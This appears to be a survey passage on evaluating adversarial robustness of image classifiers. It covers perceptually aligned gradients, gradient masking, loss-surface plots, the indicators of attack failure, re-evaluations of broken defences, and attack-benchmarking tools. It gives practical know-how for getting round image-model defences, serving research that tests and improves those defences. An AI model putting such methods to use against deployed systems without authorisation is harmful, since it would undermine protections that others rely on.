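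Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet network that had been trained on images with random noise but never on attacked ones. They chose starting images and target classes at random and ran a targeted attack for 300 steps, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. The resulting images took on coherent features of the target class, much like those from an adversarially trained network. They judged the images by eye, but the images clearly differed from those produced with an ordinary network. Because smoothing provides a guarantee of robustness, the network did not merely appear robust because the attack was weak.

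Their comparisons also show that image quality is a poor measure of how robust a model is. They tried a second smoothed network, which was also adversarially trained and was known to have much better guarantees, and saw no large difference in the images. But the images did change with the attack's objective and the amount of smoothing, $\sigma$. On the same model, maximising the target class's logit gave images that looked more like the target than minimising the cross-entropy loss did. With a large $\sigma$ the attack tended to produce one whole object, and with a small $\sigma$ it scattered parts of the object around the image.

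*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a theory of why robust models behave this way. It starts from the idea that realistic images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Moving along the manifold turns one realistic image into another, while moving off it adds something no photograph would contain. A gradient is likely to look meaningful if it points along the manifold.

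They proved that this happens exactly when a model is less sensitive to random noise off the manifold than to random noise in general. Let $u$ be random noise with a small standard deviation $\sigma$, and $u_{\text{off}}$ its off-manifold part. The change in the model's output is approximately $\nabla f \cdot u$, whose average square is $\sigma^2 \|\nabla f\|^2$. For the off-manifold part alone it is $\sigma^2 \|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2$. As the noise shrinks,

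$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u) - f(x))^2\big]} \to \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

The left side measures relative robustness off the manifold, and the right side is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off it. Suppose images have two pixels that are always equal. A gradient of (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 2), which points along the manifold, and (1, −1), which points off it. Their squared lengths are 8 and 2, so the off-manifold share is 20%. A gradient of (300, 100) has the same share and would look the same in a rescaled picture, although the output changes a hundred times as fast. The theorem concerns relative sensitivity to tiny random noise, so it doesn't establish whether a worst-case perturbation of 8/255 changes the label.

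Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, so it isn't obvious why it should reduce sensitivity more off the manifold than along it. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the model needs its sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so reducing it raises the training loss, whereas reducing sensitivity off the manifold does not. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this for deep networks.

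To test the idea, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods at many strengths. They measured alignment by comparing each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator whose gradients point towards more realistic images. As robust training got stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell first and alignment improved. Past a certain strength, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and then accuracy and alignment got worse. They call these networks excessively robust. At the extreme, a classifier that answers "cat" for every image is immune to attack, but its gradient is zero. So even the claim that robust models have recognisable perturbations holds only for models that are reasonably accurate.

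Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, give a different explanation for the noise. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. An attacker can nudge many unrelated features that each overlap slightly with the intended one, and the small effects add up. The combined perturbation looks like noise because the features are unrelated to each other. In small networks that represented 100 features with 20 hidden units, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap generally meant more vulnerability, and that adversarial training reduced both. In ImageNet networks, they found that the internal features of more robust models were easier to separate, which is only indirect evidence. Their experiments measured overlap and robustness but not how perturbations look, so that link is still theoretical.

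### Training for aligned gradients

If recognisable perturbations cause robustness, then training a model to have them should make it robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, ran this experiment without showing the model any attacked images. They added a second term to the usual training loss:

$$L_{\text{CE}}(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{c} \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\, g_c(x)\big)\Big).$$

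Here $f_c$ is the logit for class $c$, and $g_c(x)$ is a direction that should make the image look more like that class. The cosine is 1 when the gradient and $g_c(x)$ point the same way, and $\lambda$ sets how much their agreement matters. The term does not depend on the gradient's size, because other researchers had already shown that small gradients can make a model more robust.

Nobody knows the ideal $g_c$, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three pointed from the current image towards a representative of class $c$: an arbitrary training image, the class average, or the most similar image from a sample of the class. The fourth came from a diffusion model. They subtracted the direction that makes an image more realistic in general from the direction that makes it a more realistic example of class $c$. They measured robustness on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack.

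| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 | Aligned to most similar image | 80.65% | 7.51% |
| ResNet-18 | Aligned to class average | 81.41% | 11.24% |
| ResNet-18 | Aligned to one image | 79.46% | 13.50% |
| ResNet-18 | Aligned to diffusion model | 78.56% | 23.97% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 82.49% | 37.59% |
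| Vision transformer | Ordinary | 80.51% | 0.01% |
| Vision transformer | Aligned to most similar image | 79.00% | 0.15% |
| Vision transformer | Aligned to class average | 78.98% | 0.17% |
| Vision transformer | Aligned to one image | 78.06% | 0.21% |
| Vision transformer | Aligned to diffusion model | 85.75% | 22.1% |
| Vision transformer | Adversarial | 62.20% | 24.62% |

Going from 0% to 24% without any adversarial training is substantial. Increasing $\lambda$ made the images look more like their target classes and made the models more robust. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, alignment to a diffusion model gave 43.53% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 28.30% from adversarial training. Adding the alignment term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.54% to 45.78%. The networks contain no randomness or unusual components,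 so AutoAttack is a reasonable test. However, Ganz and colleagues did not report an adaptive attack, so the true figures could be lower.

But the vision transformers in the same paper are a counterexample. Ganz and colleagues judged that all three simple substitutes gave these networks more aligned gradients than ordinary training did, yet robust accuracy at 8/255 stayed at about 0.2%. The networks did become a little more robust to smaller perturbations, keeping about 14% to 15% accuracy with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, compared with 0.87% for the ordinarily trained transformer.

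It's also unclear that the recognisable images caused the gains. Training with the extra term lowered the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 12 to 15 points, so it changed much more than the look of the perturbations. It may also have smoothed the loss near the training images or made the gradients smaller, since the objective doesn't fix their size. The experiment shows that one way of producing aligned gradients also produces some robustness. A defence that produces recognisable images another way, such as by preprocessing, may not gain the same robustness.

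### A fragile defence with recognisable perturbations

The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels from an image and then reconstructs the image by matrix estimation. This technique fills gaps in a table by assuming that the rows and columns follow a few shared patterns. Given the rows (10, 20) and (20, ?), for example, it might fill in 40. The network trains on reconstructed images and, at test time, classifies a reconstruction of its input. The idea is that an adversarial perturbation depends on exact pixel values, so deleting and re-estimating pixels should destroy it.

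*ME-Net* (2019) reported better robustness than earlier defences under strong attacks, including attacks with full access to the model. Tramèr and colleagues retested the defence in 2020 with adaptive attacks. According to Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, ME-Net's perturbations were interpretable, but its robustness on CIFAR-10 was low under the adaptive attacks. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the multi-resolution model.

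Both defences transform the image before it reaches the network. ME-Net's matrix estimation keeps broad structure but tends to lose fine detail, so gradients passing through it may emphasise broad shapes whatever the network has learned, as with the multi-resolution model's preprocessing. ME-Net's random deletions also make its gradients vary between runs, which weakens a standard attack. Its preprocessing could therefore make perturbations easier to recognise while also making adversarial examples harder to find.

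### Large budgets and small ones

Researchers usually judge whether perturbations are recognisable at budgets of 32/255 or more, but robustness at 8/255 depends only on images within 8/255 of the original. A large-budget attack can follow the broad slope of the loss to another class and miss an adversarial example that differs from the original by only a few levels per pixel.

Suppose a perturbation consists of two patterns on separate sets of pixels. A coarse pattern, with a strength of $c$ levels, draws a recognisable object. A fine speckle has a strength of $d$ levels. The model's score for the correct class is

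$$s = 6 - 0.1c - 0.9\min(d, 8),$$

and the model is right as long as $s$ is positive. Each level of speckle does nine times as much damage as a level of the coarse pattern, but beyond eight levels extra speckle has no effect. Now suppose the model masks the gradient for the speckle, so that PGD only changes $c$.

| Attack | Budget (levels) | $c$ | $d$ | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5.2 | Correct |
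| PGD | 64 | 64 | 0 | −0.4 | Wrong |
| Attack that gets round the masking | 8 | 8 | 8 | −2.0 | Wrong |

PGD fails at the small budget and succeeds at the large one by drawing a clear object, but an attack that also uses the speckle can change the label with a budget of just over six levels. Someone who saw only the two PGD results would probably miss this and conclude that the model was robust.

The large-budget picture would be misleading even without masking, because PGD would increase the speckle only to eight levels but the object to 64. The object would then be eight times as strong as the speckle in the picture, although the speckle accounts for 90% of the damage at 8/255.

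Real experiments have similar gaps between budgets. Kaur and colleagues allowed an $\ell_2$ change of 40, more than 60 times the distance of 0.64 in the smoothing example above. On a 224-by-224 image, that is a typical change of about 26 levels in every colour value. Their models have a separate guarantee at small distances, so the gap is not a problem for them. For a defence with no guarantee, the images are evidence about a region far larger than the one under test.

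The two-pattern example also weakens the argument that recognisable images are evidence against gradient masking. In it, PGD optimises well at 64 levels but still misses the adversarial example at eight. Tsipras and colleagues made the argument from recognisable images for their own models, and Zhang and colleagues describe similar reasoning as a cause of the early optimism about the multi-resolution model.

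### Gradients that do not affect the prediction

Some gradients have no fixed connection to what a model predicts. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $h(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{f_i(x) + h(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x) + h(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

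Adding the same function $h$ to every logit changes each logit's gradient from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i + \nabla h$. Since $h$ can be any function, someone could choose it to make every logit's gradient look like a face without changing the model's answers.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is immune to this. For class $i$, with $p_j$ as the probability of class $j$, it is

$$\nabla L = -\nabla f_i + \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j.$$

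Adding $\nabla h$ to every logit gradient doesn't change the cross-entropy gradient. The first term changes by $-\nabla h$ and the second by $+\nabla h$, because the probabilities add up to 1. Differences between logits don't change either, so PGD takes the same path as before with either loss. An attack that maximises a single logit may take a completely different path and produce a different picture.

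*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this in practice on VGG19, a standard ImageNet network, using heatmaps that should show which part of a photograph contains a soccer ball. Changing the network without altering its probabilities badly distorted the heatmaps computed from logits but left those computed from probabilities unchanged.

The problem can arise without anyone tampering with a model, because cross-entropy training does not directly constrain the part that all the logits share. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that in ordinary networks, this part reflects how typical an image is of the training data. They tested this by training CIFAR-100 networks to model the data better or worse, and then generating images by maximising single logits. A separate classifier recognised 59% of the images from an ordinary network, 73% of those from a network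 trained to model the data better and 16% of those from one trained to model it worse. The networks' own test accuracies were much closer, at 78%, 72% and 75% respectively.

The logit that an attack maximises may contain information about images' appearance that the model never uses to choose a label. This might be why Kaur and colleagues got more convincing images from logits than from cross-entropy.

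It may also help explain the results of Ganz and colleagues, who trained the gradients of individual logits. Their simple substitutes have the form $r_c - x$, where $r_c$ is the representative image of class $c$. The $-x$ term is the same for every class, and a network can produce it by adding $-\|x\|^2/2$ to all its logits, which changes no prediction. The training therefore partly rewarded something irrelevant to robustness. The directions from the diffusion model have much less in common across classes, and they gave the most robust networks.

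Loss gradients can still mislead. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss can change its gradient enormously. A ripple with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10. Unlike the shared function, the ripple does alter the loss, but too little to show up in any accuracy figure. A researcher can rule out the problem with shared functions by making pictures from the loss or from logit differences, but ruling out ripples requires looking at how the loss changes over a distance.

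### How much a recognisable image should count

Bayes' rule turns these arguments into a rough estimate. Let $R$ mean that a model is about as robust as its designers claim, and let $A$ mean that its perturbations are recognisable. Then

$$P(R \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(A \mid R)\,P(R) + P(A \mid \text{not } R)\,P(\text{not } R)}.$$

The numbers that follow are made up for illustration. Suppose that 90% of robust models have recognisable perturbations. The probability that a model with such perturbations is robust then depends on how many fragile models have them too, and on how plausible the claim of robustness was beforehand. Zhang and colleagues write that defences without adversarial training or a proof have all been broken, so a 10% prior probability of robustness is generous for a new defence of this kind. For a standard adversarially trained model with an unremarkable score,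 50% would be cautious.

| Share of fragile models with recognisable perturbations | Confidence starting from 10% | Confidence starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 30% | 25% | 75% |
| 80% | 11% | 53% |

The 80% row represents defences whose preprocessing or training would make perturbations recognisable even if they were not robust. The images are almost worthless as evidence of robustness for these defences. An undefended control with the same preprocessing would help to show which row applies.

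Perturbations that look like noise can be stronger evidence of fragility than recognisable ones are of robustness. Suppose an attack produces recognisable images for 90% of robust models and 30% of fragile ones. A recognisable image is then three times as likely from a robust model, but noise is seven times as likely from a fragile one. Seeing noise would lower a 50% confidence that the model is robust to about 13%, and a 10% confidence to under 2%. This assumes that the attack could produce recognisable images, which depends on its budget and objective.

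It would be a mistake to treat a good AutoAttack score and recognisable images as independent evidence of robustness. In a defence like ME-Net, the same preprocessing could produce both, by masking gradients and smoothing the images. Someone who knows this and has already seen the score should be barely more confident after seeing the images.

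## Signs of failure in the attack path and the loss surface

A picture of a perturbation shows only where an attack ended up. The loss is more direct evidence of whether the attack searched well. A researcher can plot the loss around an image to see whether following the gradient could work there, and plot the loss at each step of an attack to see whether that attack made progress.

### Plotting a loss surface

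A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a plot can cover only a thin slice of the possible images. The researcher chooses two directions, $v_1$ and $v_2$, each of which assigns a change to every colour value, and computes

$$L(x + a v_1 + b v_2,\ y)$$

for a grid of values of $a$ and $b$. The original image sits at $a = b = 0$, and the loss becomes the height of the surface. A grid of 41 by 41 points takes 1,681 runs of the model. None of them needs a gradient, so masking cannot distort the heights.

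Masking can also make the chosen directions less informative. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) uses the sign of the gradient at the original image as the first direction and the sign of some perpendicular direction as the second. If the gradient is useless, the first direction is no better than the second. Pintor and colleagues instead point $v_1$ from the original image to the attack's end point, which shows the region the attack covered, and pick a $v_2$ that suits the failure they want to illustrate. Zhang and colleagues point $v_1$ at an adversarial example and choose $v_2$ at random among the perpendicular directions. Their method requires a successful attack, but it shows the loss surface between the original image and an example that a weaker attack missed.

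Plots built from sign directions can also include points outside the budget. Suppose the budget is eight levels, and $a$ and $b$ both run up to eight. In the corner where both equal eight, every pixel whose two signs agree has changed by 16 levels, and every other pixel is unchanged. Only points where $|a| + |b|$ is at most eight are sure to lie within the budget, so a peak in the corner is not evidence of a valid adversarial example.

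On a smooth surface the loss rises or falls steadily, so the gradient at one point predicts the loss at nearby points well. A spiky surface has many small peaks and pits, so the gradient describes only the nearest bump, and PGD gets stuck or jumps about. The multi-resolution model has a spiky surface. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) found a convoluted surface for a model trained on one-step attacks and a smooth one for a model trained on PGD. This is consistent with other tests of the two kinds of training.

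On a flat surface, the loss may stay low because the model is robust, or because its logits are so far apart that the cross-entropy rounds to zero everywhere. Replotting with a difference between logits separates the two cases, since a saturated model then has a visible slope. The choice of loss also affects how spiky a surface is. The same 2020 paper proposes an attack with an extra term in its loss, and all three models it plotted had smoother surfaces under that loss than under cross-entropy, with the largest change in the model trained on one-step attacks. When a surface is spiky, changing the loss may therefore be enough to make the attack work.

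A cross-entropy surface also doesn't show where the predicted label changes. At a loss of 0.8, the correct class has a probability of 45%, which may or may not be the highest of the ten. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (2019) therefore proposes plotting a "decision surface" with explicit boundaries. Plotting the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit is one way to show them, since the difference is zero exactly where the label changes.

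Many published loss surfaces show how the loss changes with the model's weights, not with the image. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018) compared both kinds of surface. It found no clear relation between robustness and the shape of the surface over weights, but the surface over images was distinctly different for a more robust model than for a less robust one.

To draw the attack path on the surface, the researcher projects each saved image onto the slice. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are perpendicular and have length 1, the image at step $t$ goes at

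$$a_t = v_1 \cdot (x^t - x), \qquad b_t = v_2 \cdot (x^t - x).$$

However, PGD doesn't stay in the slice. A perturbation of length 10 with $a_t = 6$ and $b_t = 0$ is 8 units away from the slice, so the height of the surface at $(6, 0)$ is the loss of a different image. Pintor and colleagues put a second plot under each surface, showing the actual loss at every step. This second plot is the accurate one where the two disagree.

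### What a slice can hide

A random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given harmful direction. In 3,072 dimensions, the typical cosine between them is $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.018, so moving 100 units along the random direction moves the input about two units along the harmful one. A slice with a random $v_2$ is therefore close to a one-dimensional plot along $v_1$.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) measured how much the choice of image matters. For each of 500 correctly classified images, it searched for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations that each fooled the model. An ordinary ImageNet network had more than 50 of them for 30% of the images. For an adversarially trained version, at budgets of 10 levels or more, the search found no adversarial direction aligned with the gradient for about 80% of the images, which is consistent with masking, but it found at least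 90 for most of the others. A plot of this model's loss surface around a single image, with $v_1$ along the gradient, would probably look harmless.

Averaging over images doesn't solve this. *Efficient Two-Step Adversarial Defense for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares models by summing the loss over the whole MNIST set of handwritten digits, and its own defence has the flattest surface. But spikes that fall in different places for different images cancel out in a sum, so the total can be flat even when the surfaces for individual images are spiky. The grid can also miss spikes. Its 41 points between −8 and +8 levels are 0.4 levels apart, and narrower ripples can fall between them.

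Spikes in a slice of the loss surface are a good reason to distrust a gradient attack, but their absence is only weak evidence that the attack is reliable. The 2020 paper on guided attacks treated a smooth surface as verification that its defence did not mask gradients, which is a stronger conclusion than the plot supports.

### Gradients that are missing or unstable

Pintor and colleagues turned such signs into six automatic checks, which they call indicators of attack failure. Two examine the loss surface on ten images before the attack starts, and the other four examine the attack itself. Pintor and colleagues define an attack as minimising a loss rather than maximising one, so progress appears as a falling curve.

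The first check, for unavailable gradients, triggers if the gradient at the image is exactly zero or computing it returns an error. With a zero gradient, every frame is identical and the loss curve is a horizontal line. If some component has no derivative, the remedy is BPDA. If the logits are too far apart, the remedy is to compute the loss directly from them, without converting them to probabilities. A gradient of $10^{-20}$ passes this check, although an attack that moves in proportion to the gradient would hardly move.

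The check for unstable predictions measures how much the loss varies right next to the image:

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right).$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss at the image and $L_i$ is the loss at one of $s = 100$ random points within 0.001 of it, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The check triggers when $V$ reaches 10%. If the loss at the image is 0.5 and the losses at the random points differ from it by 0.2 on average, $V$ is 40%.

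In Pintor and colleagues' measurements, $V$ averaged 0.06% for an adversarially trained model and 2% for an ordinary one. It was 41% for the k-winners-take-all defence and 100% for a defence that transforms the image at random. K-winners-take-all keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image switch neurons on and off. Any threshold from 10% to 30% would have separated the good cases from the bad. Dividing by $L_0$ could cause false alarms for very confident models, since a change in loss from 0.0001 to 0.00012 counts as 20%.

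One sign of failure is that the loss jumps up and down along the attack path with no trend. If the model is random, a second run from the same starting point looks different, and the remedy is expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages over the model's randomness. K-winners-take-all is deterministic, so the attacker adds random noise to the image and averages over that instead, which smooths the loss surface.

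### Silent success

An attack can find an adversarial example and then discard it. Suppose PGD runs for five steps on a picture of a cat, and the model labels the successive images cat, cat, dog, dog, cat. The third and fourth images are adversarial examples within the budget. If the software returns only the fifth, the evaluator counts the model as robust on this picture. If this happens on 20 of 100 images and the model resists the attack on another 60, the reported robust accuracy is 80% instead of 60%.

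Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of the four most-used attack libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. They argue that every defence evaluated with the faulty code needs re-evaluating. AutoAttack has a related flaw. When it finds no adversarial example, it returns the original image, which is useless for transferring the attack to another model.

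The label can change back for several reasons. PGD's steps have a fixed size, so it may overshoot a narrow region of wrong labels, and on a spiky surface it can leave such a region as easily as it entered. The label can also become correct again while the attack is still increasing the loss it maximises. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 40% and another class has 45%, so the label is wrong and the cross-entropy is 0.92. At the next step, the correct class has 35% and two others have 33% and 32%. The label is now correct, although the cross-entropy has risen to 1.05.

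The indicator triggers when the final image is not adversarial but an earlier one was. In a plot of the path, the label changes and then changes back. The remedy is to save the best image found during the attack and return it. "Best" has to mean the strongest image among those that fooled the model, because in the example with the probabilities, saving the image with the highest cross-entropy would have discarded the adversarial image.

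*Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, shows the effect on five CIFAR-10 images and a k-winners-take-all model. The model appeared robust on all five against 100 steps of Foolbox's PGD at 8/255. SecML-Torch's own PGD, which keeps the best image, fooled it on two, and adding EoT raised that to four. The tutorial is an illustration more than a measurement, because it uses only five images and the two PGD programs may differ in other ways. Pintor and colleagues' larger test of the same kind of defence found silent success on 23 of 100 images.

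Keeping the best image is risky when the model is random. Suppose a model misclassifies a harmless image 2% of the time. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%, and the attack would record a success that was mostly luck. The evaluator should run the saved image through the model several more times before counting it as a success.

### Incomplete optimisation

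An attack that stops while the loss is still falling hasn't shown what it can do. To detect this, Pintor and colleagues replace the loss at each step with the lowest loss so far, $\hat L$, and compare its fall over the last $k$ of $n$ steps with its fall over the whole run:

$$D(x) = \frac{\left|\hat L^{(n)} - \hat L^{(n-k)}\right|}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)} - \min_i \hat L^{(i)}}.$$

They use $k = 10$, and the check triggers when $D$ reaches 1%. The following invented run has only six steps, so it uses $k = 3$.

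| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Lowest so far | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The lowest loss fell from 1.3 to 1.0 over the last three steps and from 2.0 to 1.0 overall, so $D = 0.3/1.0 = 30\%$ and the check triggers. Suppose the attack continues for six more steps with losses of 0.96, 0.95, 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.95. The lowest loss so far is 0.95 at both step 9 and step 12, so $D = 0$. $D$ is calculated from the lowest loss so far so that small fluctuations like these don't affect it.

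The remedy is to use more steps or a larger step size. When $k = 10$, a ten-step attack that makes any progress always triggers the check, because the last ten steps are the whole run. For example, PGD on the four-pixel classifier above reaches the worst case after four steps, but a ten-step run would still give $D = 100\%$. Such a false alarm only leads to a longer run, and Pintor and colleagues chose a strict threshold because they considered a missed failure far worse.

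If the check raises no warning, this attack has stopped improving, but it may be stuck. For example, if the gradient is zero from the start, the loss never changes and the attack looks as if it has converged. Loss curves also don't measure robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* found similar curves for models with very different robust accuracy.

### Attacks on the wrong model and attacks that get stuck

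When an attack is computed on a substitute model, as with the JPEG defence described earlier, the transfer-failure indicator triggers if an image fools the substitute but not the target. The problem is visible in the attack path when the researcher plots the loss of the same images on both models, because the loss falls on the substitute and hardly moves on the target. The remedy is an adaptive attack that includes every component of the defence. Designing one takes human judgement.

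The sixth indicator comes from rerunning the attack without a perturbation budget. An attack with no limit should always succeed, so a single failure among ten images triggers the indicator. Along the attack path, the loss falls into a flat basin and stays there, even though the perturbation can be any size. Pintor and colleagues recommend changing the loss so that the attack avoids the basin, but note that this, too, is hard to automate.

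An evaluator first fixes missing and unstable gradients, then runs the attack on all images and looks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If none of these appears and the attack still fails, the evaluator runs it again with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

### Seven defences re-evaluated

Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to seven published defences, using 100 test images for each. They repeated each defence's original evaluation, ran AutoAttack's two PGD variants, and then fixed the original attack using the indicators as a guide. The table gives robust accuracy and, for AutoAttack, shows the lower of the two variants' results.

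| Defence | Original attack | AutoAttack's PGD | Repaired attack | Indicators triggered by the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure |
| K-winners-take-all | 67% | 28% | 9% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation |
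| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| Detector of adversarial examples | 77% | 3% | 1% | Incomplete optimisation, transfer failure, unconstrained failure |
| JPEG compression | 85% directly, 74% by transfer | 51% by transfer | 1% | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 3% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |

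Some repairs were trivial. The original evaluation of the diverse ensemble used ten steps of PGD, and increasing this to 100 steps reduced robust accuracy from 48% to zero. The detector's evaluation left the sign function out of PGD, so tiny gradients produced tiny steps. The attack on k-winners-take-all took more work to repair. The new version averaged over 2,000 noisy copies at a time, kept the best image and ran for longer. Even then, 6% of images triggered the check for incomplete optimisation, so the robust accuracy of 9% may still be too high.

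For four of the seven defences, the better of AutoAttack's PGD variants, which needed no diagnosis, did about as well as the repaired attack. The repairs made a large difference for the other three, where the model was noisy or had a component without a derivative. The choice of variant also mattered. Against the detector, cross-entropy left 3% robust accuracy and the ratio of logit differences left 68%. Against defensive distillation, cross-entropy left 99% and the ratio of logit differences left 0%.

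Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because researchers already knew that the original evaluations were wrong, so the study is not a blind test. The exception is deep neural rejection, which nobody had broken before. Four of its designers also co-wrote the indicators paper. This defence adds a "reject" class for suspicious images, and the original attack kept getting trapped there. As controls, Pintor and colleagues attacked an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one with 100 steps of PGD. Robust accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 48% for the adversarially trained one, and no indicator triggered for either.

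### Alarms on six benchmark models

They then ran AutoAttack's two PGD variants on six more recent models, most of them from RobustBench. All six triggered only the unconstrained-failure indicator. A model by Stutz and colleagues kept 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, and the unlimited attack failed on all ten images. The other five kept between 47% and 65%, and the unlimited attack failed on two to five images out of ten. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable.

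That seems right for the model at 90%, because its score is far above anything on the leaderboard and the attack couldn't fool it even with no limit. The case against the other five is weaker. Pintor and colleagues did not go on to lower these models' scores with a repaired attack, as they had for the seven defences. An attack that gets stuck a long way from the original image may also still work well within eight levels of it. And the adversarially trained control passed this check under plain PGD, whereas the six models were tested with AutoAttack's variants, so the difference in attacks may partly explain the alarm.

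An indicator that doesn't trigger is even weaker evidence than one that does. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may still succeed when none of the six indicators triggers, and compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bug without showing that a program has none. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) shows what automatic tests can miss. It places a small extra network in front of an ordinary classifier and combines several such models at random. The extra network is fully differentiable, so a search for missing derivatives would find nothing. These ensembles came close to the best AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but had almost no accuracy under adaptive attacks. With an adversarially trained classifier behind the extra network, the AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 was 90.8%, about 17 points above the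 best model on RobustBench.

### Automated tools since then

AutoAttack now prints a warning when it detects zero gradients or randomness. In 2021 Yao, Bielik and colleagues introduced a program that assembles an adaptive attack from reusable parts, such as different losses and ways around a non-differentiable component. It outperformed AutoAttack on a set of 24 defences, but Pintor and colleagues note that it needs much more computing time and doesn't diagnose why an attack failed.

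Later work has tested the attacks themselves. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on up to nine models. They allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the model per image and always kept the best image, since many libraries still returned the last one. Their score, called optimality, compares an attack with the best result that any of the attacks achieved on each image:

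$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

Here $\rho$ is clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the combined best attack leaves no image correctly classified, $A$ is the area under an attack's curve of robust accuracy against budget, and $A^*$ is that area for the combined best attack. If $\rho = 0.9$, $\varepsilon_0 = 10$ and $A^* = 3$, an attack with $A = 6$ scores $(9-6)/(9-3) = 50\%$.

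The same attack can score very differently in different libraries. On CIFAR-10, with distance measured as the sum of all pixel changes, the original code for AutoAttack's PGD scored 90.9% and ART's version about 26%. ART restarts the attack five times by default, which used up the allowed passes, so allowing more would probably narrow the gap. On ImageNet, with the usual limit on the change to each pixel, the original code scored 39.1% and the AdvLib library's version scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the two used different losses. They also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash. No single attack matched the best result for every image, which supports running several. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 summary, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues advise practitioners to audit an attack's code before relying on its results.

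SecML-Torch can record the loss, label, perturbation size and gradient size at every step, which makes an attack's path easier to inspect. Its example *PGD Attack with TensorBoard Tracking* attacks 20 CIFAR-10 images. The model labels 19 of them correctly at first and none correctly at the end. There were 19 label changes in total, which suggests that each of those 19 labels changed once and never changed back, so silent success was not a problem here.

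*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a tool that screens a model for gradient masking before running any computationally intensive attack. One of its tests estimates how much further the loss could rise within the perturbation budget, based on the gradient where the attack stopped. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations flagged by the screen did mask their gradients. That figure does not measure how many models with masked gradients the screen misses, which is the more dangerous error.

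Language models may eventually be able to design an attack for a particular defence, the part of the process that resists automation. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how far attacks written by language-model agents reduce the accuracy of published image defences. According to Talluri, the best agent broke 75% of the defences simplified into exercises but only 13% of those in researchers' original code, while another model broke 54% and 21%, respectively. Those results date from early 2025, and current agents program much better, so their success rates are probably far higher.

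## Experiments that compare attack paths across models

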